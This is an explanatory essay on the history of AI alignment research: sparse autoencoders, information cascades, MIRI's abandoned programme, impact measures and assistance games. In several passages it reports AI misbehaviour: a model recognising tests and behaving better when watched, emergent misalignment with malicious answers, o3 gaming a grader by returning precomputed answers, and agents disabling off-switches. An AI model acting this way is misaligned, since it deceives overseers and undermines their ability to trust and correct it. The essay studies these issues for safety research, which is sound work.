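The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this "steering vector" while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did not provide a better direction than this one pair of prompts. The team acknowledges that subtracting the vector could have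 caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that it did.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He argues that researchers who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His group had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models specially trained to be easy to understand. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of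 understanding.

One reply to Gao was that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that the pragmatic researchers already seek an approximate understanding. Richard Ngo made a different criticism of the DeepMind post. He thinks important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team partly agrees that some people should work this way, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer to. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to combining the aims of understanding the machine and improving the measured result, and tells researchers to commit to one.

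The disagreement is partly about timelines. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five years. Someone who expects it to take longer, or who thinks today's methods will fail on the systems that matter, has more reason to agree with Gao.

### What researchers use SAEs for in 2026

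Work on SAEs did not collapse. Gemma Scope 2, a new version of the DeepMind team's public SAE collection, came out three weeks after the team explained its change of direction. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that 30–60 full-time staff worked on that agenda, fewer than the 50–100 on sparse coding.

Researchers have also changed what they use SAEs for. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to track how training changes a language model. Other researchers apply SAEs to models of proteins and to medical images. The studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues collected include attempts to detect invented facts, locate hidden backdoors and choose better training data. Of the 12 studies on speech, images and other media, 11 date from 2026.

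Their advice on when to use an SAE is close to DeepMind's. Someone who wants to predict a known property should start with a well-made probe, and someone who wants to change a model's behaviour should first try a direction taken from its activations. On a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, such directions scored 84.5 and SAE directions scored 42.3, though the two methods were applied to different layers, which may explain part of the gap. SAEs are more useful to someone who does not yet know what to look for. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a position paper titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns" from that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

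A transcoder, one of the SAE's newer relatives, imitates what part of a model does to its activations instead of rebuilding the activations themselves. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025) summarises, replaces parts of a model with transcoders that span several layers, then draws a graph of how their features affect one another. Researchers used this method to find that a model sometimes plans ahead. The DeepMind team says that such tools have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs.

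Basic doubts about SAE features remain. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the features from these models scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

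### Information cascades

A bandwagon is a rapid inflow of researchers who join partly because they see others joining. Following others can be reasonable, since they may know something. But in 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how it can mislead a whole group of sensible people, which they called an information cascade.

Suppose a new research topic is equally likely to be promising or unpromising. Researchers decide one after another whether to join. Each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not those researchers' impressions. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own impression.

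| Researcher | Earlier choices | Own impression | Chance that the topic is promising | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Good | 70% | Joins |
| Second | 1 joined | Good | 84% | Joins |
| Third | 2 joined | Bad | 70% | Joins |
| Hundredth | 99 joined | Bad | 70% | Joins |

The third researcher has a bad impression but can infer that the first two had good ones, which outweigh it, so the third joins anyway. Everyone can work out that the third would have joined whether their own impression was good or bad, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and everyone after are then in the same position, so a hundred people could join based on only the first two impressions.

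If the topic is unpromising, the chance that the first two researchers are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the chance that both are right is 49%. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that everyone eventually joins an unpromising topic is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If the hundred researchers shared their impressions and followed the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

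A cascade is also easy to stop. A published negative experiment that is no more reliable than one person's impression cancels one of the two good impressions behind the cascade. The next researcher with a bad impression then has balanced evidence and stays out, however many people have already joined.

### Whether SAEs were a cascade

Some of the history fits this model. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso recalls great excitement in 2023 and especially 2024, followed by people telling him that SAEs did not work. He calls the second reaction an overcorrection. We would expect such a sudden change of opinion if most people had been confident because others were. Researchers also published few failures before 2025, so those with private doubts had little to compare them with.

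One reader of the DeepMind post described a related case from 2023. He and others had found that a very simple method, subtracting the average activations for one class of examples from those for another, worked well for classifying text and steering models. The result appeared only as one figure in a paper on representation engineering, and he later thought a separate paper might have drawn more attention. The group did not compare the method with SAEs because people were just discovering SAEs at the time.

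But people in a cascade see only each other's choices, whereas newcomers to SAE research could see why others had joined. Researchers shared their code, their trained SAEs and long lists of features, and anyone could type a sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website, and see which features it activated.

Everyone was looking at the same kind of evidence. Many features did seem meaningful, but few people had checked whether a simpler method would do as well. If a hundred researchers are impressed by the same demonstration, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion, even if they all speak freely. Sharing impressions would have corrected the cascade in the example, because each person's errors there were independent, but only a comparison with other methods could expose the mistake about sparse autoencoders.

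The departures do not look like the end of a cascade either. The DeepMind researchers had invested heavily in SAEs, and they designed their own test and waited for results from several other groups before moving away from them. Newcomers, who should be the first to leave a fashion, kept publishing on SAEs.

If SAEs had made models readable, almost every other part of alignment research would have become easier, so even a small chance of success justified a serious attempt. But much of the field was wrong to spend a year or more improving SAEs without testing them against simpler methods. Linear probes were already familiar, and researchers could have compared SAEs with them as soon as they had SAEs for a capable model. The episode was a sensible bet that researchers checked too late, with some features of a bandwagon. The DeepMind team abandoned the hope that SAEs would reveal a model's true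 concepts, but many others kept using SAEs.

### Emergent misalignment

Another topic grew quickly after February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour in general. In its advice to researchers, Google DeepMind cites it as an example of a finding that "went viral", and warns that many people will have the same idea about what to study next.

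Researchers who moved into emergent misalignment had a firmer basis for doing so than those who moved into SAEs. The effect had been observed, and a newcomer can train a small model on bad examples and see whether it occurs, so other groups would soon have found out if it had been a mistake. The Betley experiment also showed that insecure code alone was not the cause, because the model did not become malicious when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a class on security.

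It also gave researchers a clear task for comparing methods. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to prevent emergent misalignment without changing the training data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by blocking, during training, the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. SAEs were useful here too. Researchers at OpenAI used one to look for what had changed inside a misaligned model and found a feature associated with villainous characters.

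Even if an effect is real, a bandwagon could still waste effort on it. Many groups may run nearly the same experiment, and they may learn little about how misalignment would arise in ordinary training by studying a model deliberately trained on bad examples. Repeating the original result cannot show whether it applies to ordinary training, just as finding more interpretable features could not show that SAEs were better than a linear probe.

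## Stopping for lack of progress: MIRI's 2017 research programme

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research programme, although nobody had refuted it and MIRI could afford to continue. MIRI (2020) quoted Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This is one of the field's clearest cases of researchers stopping for lack of progress, but also one of the hardest to learn from, because MIRI kept the technical results private.

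### What MIRI disclosed

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. Nate Soares (2018) outlined these directions in *2018 Update*. They grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier.

The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent works for many kinds of tasks, but people can't easily tell how the resulting network does them. MIRI wanted a method that was just as general but transparent from the start, even if it was slower and harder to use. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking they could make fully understandable without going back to the hand-written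 rules of early AI. They built software to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied on a computer, and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to mathematical reasoning about programs. They hoped to learn, among other things, whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation goes on inside an optimiser.

Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students now learn to handle without trouble. MIRI's earlier theoretical work had the same purpose, but only an unusual kind of mathematician could contribute to it. Soares thought good engineers could speed up the new work. He reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem,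 and promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

### Why most of it was private

MIRI's policy was to keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of optimisation might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares did not know whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can.

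Soares's other reasons had to do with speed. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided large areas of thought when they might have to publish what they found, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much from them.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, and would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere. He did not mention that if the programme failed, nobody outside MIRI would be able to find out why.

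### From optimism to "largely failed"

At the end of 2019 the programme was still growing. MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, expected to have 20 by February 2020, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019). Soares reported that he felt less confused every week, but he was disappointed at how much time he had spent improving his own concepts. He had expected more exciting results by then, though he still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

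A year later they had not. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. He and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the work, some moved to other experiments, and some left MIRI.

Part of Soares's explanation for the decision was that researchers have to solve alignment before someone builds an AI that needs it, so an approach can be too slow even if it would eventually succeed. Suppose a programme needs another 15 years. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 30 years should continue, and someone who expects it in 10 should look for something faster, even if they agree about the research. MIRI's decision therefore depended on its forecasts about AI as well as its results.

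The history fits a programme that stopped for lack of progress. Its leaders grew less confident over several years, blamed slow results, and named no decisive objection. Soares also had little reason to exaggerate the failure, since he had been recruiting for the programme a year earlier. But outsiders have only MIRI's account of how much progress there was. They also can't judge progress by whether newcomers took up the work, as they usually could, because MIRI kept it secret.

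### The money

MIRI had some trouble raising money before it stopped the programme. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), its appeal at the end of 2019 brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors said they disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or could not judge its work without more publications. Other possible reasons for the decline included the low price of cryptocurrency and a change in US tax law.

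Larger funders made up for most of this. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, a total of roughly $6.4 million. It spent slightly over $7.4 million, but it had started 2020 with enough cash for more than a year. MIRI described its funding situation as "good" and held no fundraiser that winter.

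MIRI received two large gifts five months later. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports gifts worth $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year up to 2024, but together the gifts came to well over twice its annual budget. MIRI did not return to the 2017 programme as its main work. Its yearly spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2024). A shortage of money cannot explain why the programme stayed closed after these gifts, and there is little sign that it explains the original decision.

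### Agent foundations and the change of strategy

Some readers thought MIRI had abandoned more of its research than it had. *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* said that MIRI had apparently abandoned its main approach to understanding agency, and asked for other ideas. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it was scaling back the 2017 directions but not its work on agent foundations. The mistake was understandable, because Soares had described the new work in 2018 as "quite contiguous" with the old.

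MIRI continued to publish work on agency that year. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how we choose to describe a situation, whereas older models assume a boundary. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

During 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan and supported both lines of research on a smaller scale. In 2023 they turned to policy and communication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made the deadline seem closer. They were also surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings about extinction. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communication over research, with the aim of an international agreement to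 halt progress towards AI smarter than people. At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that the organisation was still best at research.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant's agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it continue as a separate group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. The reader who thought in 2020 that MIRI had given up on understanding agency was wrong, but MIRI's leaders reached much the same position less than four years later.

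The theorists lost their funding because their sponsors had lost hope, and they became independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and asked the public for donations. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing the team's future and then applying for grants and jobs. A new network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. According to a comment on MIRI (2024), AFFINE received relatively little, and the group still had no new institution to host it. MIRI expected to end the year with reserves of $16 million.

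### A verdict on every similar approach?

In late 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a postmortem of the field, arguing that most of its researchers avoid the hard parts of the problem. Kosoy replied in a comment that he had left out the history of MIRI. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", she wrote, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. She thought MIRI's pessimism also discouraged people because they reasoned that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

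Kosoy thinks this inference is a mistake. She credits MIRI with important progress in agent foundations, but says it could have achieved much more. She criticises its poor organisation, its lack of attention to earlier research, and its tendency to listen mainly to itself. If she is right, MIRI's failure was due partly to these faults.

She knew MIRI well because she had been on its payroll, which she says had made her uncomfortable about criticising it. She also runs a theoretical research programme, so she has an interest in persuading people that the approach is still alive. She doesn't specify in her comment which of MIRI's statements she means by its declaration of defeat.

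Some people have reasoned as she describes. In another online discussion, a reader noted that MIRI had stopped funding technical research although it could afford to continue, and argued that its leaders' judgement should count in assessing other neglected approaches too. Someone replied that MIRI was probably right about the work it had been funding, but that its judgement did not extend to newer theoretical ideas, most of which Soares and Yudkowsky had not been following. Nobody has counted how many people changed their plans because of MIRI. Language models were improving quickly in the same years, which gave researchers a separate reason to leave theory.

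### What one team's failure shows

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that theoretical research of MIRI's general kind can solve the alignment problem in time. Call this probability p, and let s be the chance that one particular team succeeds if the problem can be solved this way. If it can't, the team is certain to fail. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the problem is solvable this way after the team has failed is

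p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

With p at 50%, the result depends heavily on s.

| Team's chance if the problem is solvable | Team's overall chance | Estimate that it is solvable, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 20% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |

An outsider should nearly give up on the problem if the team would almost certainly have solved it had it been solvable. If the team was likely to fail either way, its failure is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

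People at MIRI have mostly described the programme as a long shot. In 2018 Soares called it "blue sky" research. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025), the MIRI employee Duncan Sabien described a research push based on a speculative idea "that had a shot at being amazing". He said it was "absolutely the right bet" but produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021 but apparently meant the same programme. These descriptions suggest that one of the table's first two rows applies, with a fall of between one and six percentage points.

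Someone who believed Soares's forecast in 2019 that exciting results would come fairly soon would have started with a higher estimate, and should lower it further. But they should also trust MIRI's judgement of research less, including its later judgement that other theoretical work was too slow.

Soares's three possible explanations have different consequences for other researchers. Suppose the outsider splits the original 50% equally, with a 25% chance that MIRI's theory was sound and a 25% chance that it was flawed but some other theory would work. If the theory was sound, MIRI had a 40% chance of carrying it out, so its overall chance of success was 10%, as in the table's second row.

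| Possibility | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's theory was sound | 25% | 17% |
| It was flawed, but another theory would work | 25% | 28% |
| No theory of this kind would work in time | 50% | 56% |

The failure lowers the outsider's confidence in MIRI's theory by a third, but lowers their confidence in this kind of research by only a ninth. The chance that a different theory is the right one rises slightly. Someone choosing between theories should therefore move away from MIRI's, but that doesn't mean they should give up on theory altogether.

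Repeated failures would be stronger evidence that a problem is unsolvable. If ten independent teams all failed, each having had a 20% chance of success on a solvable problem, the estimated probability that the problem is solvable would fall from 50% to about 10%. But teams that share the same assumptions tend to fail together, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. A commenter on MIRI's change of strategy guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them thought along similar lines.

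The leaders' pessimism could justify a larger change if it came from something they had discovered, since they had seen results that outsiders had not. But Soares said he did not know why the project had failed, so he probably had not found an obstacle facing every theory. His and Yudkowsky's low opinion of other groups' proposals also predated the failure, and MIRI said the failure had not changed it. If they would have held that opinion whatever the programme produced, it is not evidence of what the programme found. Their decision to stop also depended on their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, so it should carry less weight with anyone who expects that to take longer.

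When MIRI published the Löbian obstacle in 2013, other researchers could see which assumption caused the trouble and try to do without it. The 2017 programme gave them no comparable problem to work on. A researcher who gave up theory because MIRI had done so was much like a late member of an information cascade, who can see what others chose but not their evidence.

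## Displacement by new technology

Some alignment ideas from the 2010s were designed for agents with an explicit reward or utility function. When researchers turned to language models, they could lose interest in such an idea before anyone had properly tested it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the available tools often determine which ideas in computing succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get sufficiently precise parts. Others rediscovered its main concepts a century later.

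Hooker's main example is neural networks. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each number inside a network should change, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But training a network requires vast numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors handled too slowly. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI researchers favoured, were also better suited to systems of logical rules than to neural networks. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers began training them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

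The comparison with alignment is imperfect. Neural networks would have been useful in 1985 to anyone with the right hardware, but a safety method may be useless if it guards against a fault that new AI systems don't have. In that case, researchers are right to drop it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Impact measures are meant for agents whose reward function omits something its designers care about. If a cleaning robot's reward depends only on how quickly it cleans, it has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so they penalise large effects of any kind, which requires them to define "large".

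Alexander Turner's answer was that an action has a large effect if it changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this into a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Besides the reward for the task, R, the designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these if it took action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

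Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

In one gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, a crate stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the crate into a corner, where it will stay permanently. On a longer route, it pushes the crate aside. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, the agent could collect 10 under each if it did nothing, and λ is 0.6. Pushing the crate into the corner changes these values to 2, 9 and 11. The changes add up to 10, so the penalty is 0.6 × 10/30 = 0.2. Pushing it aside changes each value by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.03. The goal is worth 1 either way, so if the two routes are otherwise about equal, the agent takes the longer one without having been told that crates matter.

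The penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more under almost any reward function. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach. The table gives the results on all five gridworlds.

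| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

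As few as five random auxiliary rewards made the agent behave cautiously. But the AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, and the shutdown came slightly later.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP to SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, AUP earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. It did less well on other tasks, preventing only a quarter of the side effects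 on one, and causing 63% of them while earning less reward on another. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

### Known weaknesses

AUP compares every action with doing nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway.

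They also describe a problem with undoing effects. Because AUP makes a new comparison at each step, an agent that has rescued a vase has no reason to put it back on the belt. But suppose an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so that the wind will knock over a vase. A version of AUP that looks ahead penalises the agent for the vase's fall when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. The agent should undo some of its effects but not others, and no known baseline distinguished between them.

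The third difficulty is that small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. An agent that could foresee them all would see that even moving around changes the weather. With a high λ, it would do nothing. If λ were low, it might accept causing a hurricane as readily as causing a harmless change in the wind. Lindner and colleagues concluded that an impact measure needs some notion of which effects are bad.

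This threatened much of the appeal of impact measures, which was that they might work without anyone specifying human values. A participant in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion, accepted that a useful measure might have to draw on values, but argued that this would not matter as long as designing the measure was easier than teaching a machine everything people value.

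### Why its authors stopped

Turner worked on impact measures from 2018 and had left the subject by mid-2022. His hopes were limited even when he explained the idea in a series of posts as TurnTrout. He gave a 65% chance that some version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks and agents less capable than people, but only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists.

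In his 2022 retrospective *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Alex Turner called attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact measure he had developed, "pointless for AGI alignment" and wished he had stopped working on it much earlier. He thought he had stayed with familiar problems because he enjoyed proving theorems. That spring his colleague Quintin Pope had shown him a new theory of how human values form, which later became shard theory. It made him more hopeful about alignment but less hopeful about AUP and several other older methods, although it gave him no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for them and could admit this only once he had something better. Another researcher who had moved on from impact measures agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, beyond clarifying people's thinking.

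Turner gave a technological reason in October 2024. He had expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, but it had come from systems that learn language. He found it hard to imagine that a robot run by a language model would break vases to finish cleaning a room sooner when it understood what its owner wanted, and he thought that if it did break one, the likely cause would be clumsiness.

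This is the clearest statement of displacement by anyone who worked on impact measures, but Turner made it two years after he stopped working on them. In his 2022 account, he attributes stopping to a new theory and his own doubts. Language models are therefore a better explanation for why few people have returned to impact measures than for why Turner stopped.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, designers do not have to write down the right reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot who share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does, and both do well only if it succeeds.

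In one example, a person who wants office supplies makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the person slightly prefers paperclips, with θ at 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that expects this behavior would learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each to show that they want both, and the robot understands this, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such teaching because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

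The framework also seemed promising for safety, because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that this can fail if the robot's set of possible reward functions does not include the right one.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks for two reasons. The assistant has to plan while keeping track of every goal the user might have, which quickly takes too much computation. It also needs a good model of how people respond to what it does. RLHF requires neither, since it needs only people's judgements of finished answers, and it therefore took over the practical task that assistance games had addressed in theory. RLHF had begun with simple agents in toy environments, as *What just happened?* recounts, but it transferred easily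 to language models.

RLHF left part of the problem unsolved. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it rewards deception when people are fooled into approving of unhelpful answers. It also gives a system little incentive to ask what the user meant, because people rate each answer separately. The researchers built an assistance game in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 actions. The builder and the new assistant together completed 80%, with the builder taking only 158 actions. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning hardly helped. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

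Research on assistance games continued in 2026, partly on language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game", in which the assistant is unsure what the user intends and can ask. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes exact planning as too slow for a working robot, and solves only problems in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn.

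### Whether language models solved value specification

Impact measures and assistance games both responded to an older argument that nobody could safely tell a powerful machine what to do:

1. A powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything that its stated goal leaves out.
2. Human values have too many parts for anyone to write them all down.
3. Any goal that people write down will therefore leave out something important, and the optimiser will sacrifice it.

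Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2007 with a wish-granting machine whose owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building. It blows up the building, and the explosion throws her body clear.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued that GPT-4 had undermined the second premise. Nobody had written human values into it, but it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. It would rate the explosion as a bad outcome if someone described it. People could also use its judgements to score another system's plans, so they no longer needed a complete list of values. Barnett thought one part of the problem had turned out to be much easier than MIRI and others had suggested, and that they should acknowledge this, but he did not claim that alignment was solved.

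Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand what people wanted but pursue something else. In their view, the hard part is making human values the AI's own goal, and GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are no evidence that anyone can do this.

The reply does not fully answer Barnett, whose claim was about specification as well as understanding. If people can turn a model's knowledge of values into a score, they can produce something that was impossible under the second premise. The best remaining objection is that such a score may be accurate only for ordinary cases. A far more capable system would search for whatever scored highest, and might find strange plans that the model wrongly approved.

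They also disagreed about what alignment researchers used to believe, and Barnett was right about only some of those researchers. He cited a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things. The post attributed the problem to simple reward functions, even for robots that coped well with unfamiliar situations. Shah has since said that when he entered the field in 2017, he thought of alignment as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimise, a view he now calls clearly wrong. But Paul Christiano had long expected AI to predict people's approval well before it became dangerous. He was more worried about plans too complicated for people to judge, and about systems that behave well only until they can take control. Abram Demski had also warned Turner that a method that stopped household robots from breaking vases might fail for a superintelligence.

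GPT-4 showed that AI can gain knowledge of human values without people entering it by hand, contrary to earlier expectations. Whether a system acts on that knowledge is a separate question, which experiments can partly answer.

### Reward hacking and side effects in language-model agents

METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the grading software had already calculated. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of runs. It may have cheated more on the first set because it could see all the scoring code. METR also found that models' responses expressed disapproval of such strategies when it asked about them.

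These results support MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. They are much weaker evidence that a capable AI will have goals of its own. Companies now train models with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score, such as making a program pass its tests. A model that passes by a trick gets the same reward as one that does the work, so the models may just have learned to use tricks where they are available.

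Side effects and AUP have also reappeared. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play text adventures in which lying, stealing or hurting someone can help the player. In one game, its rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% when it pursued reward without constraint. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a model may reasonably treat a lie to a fictional character as part of the game.

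Overman and Bayati then added a penalty modelled on AUP's. Nobody can calculate what a language model could achieve under random reward functions, so they replaced the Q_i with scores from five smaller models, each of which checked for one kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty. The further an action's scores were from those of a safe alternative, the larger the penalty. They also adjusted λ automatically, raising it after a violation and lowering it after safe actions. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a separate test on a coding agent that they had told to misbehave, the violation rate also stayed close to the 10% target, but the share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 15%.

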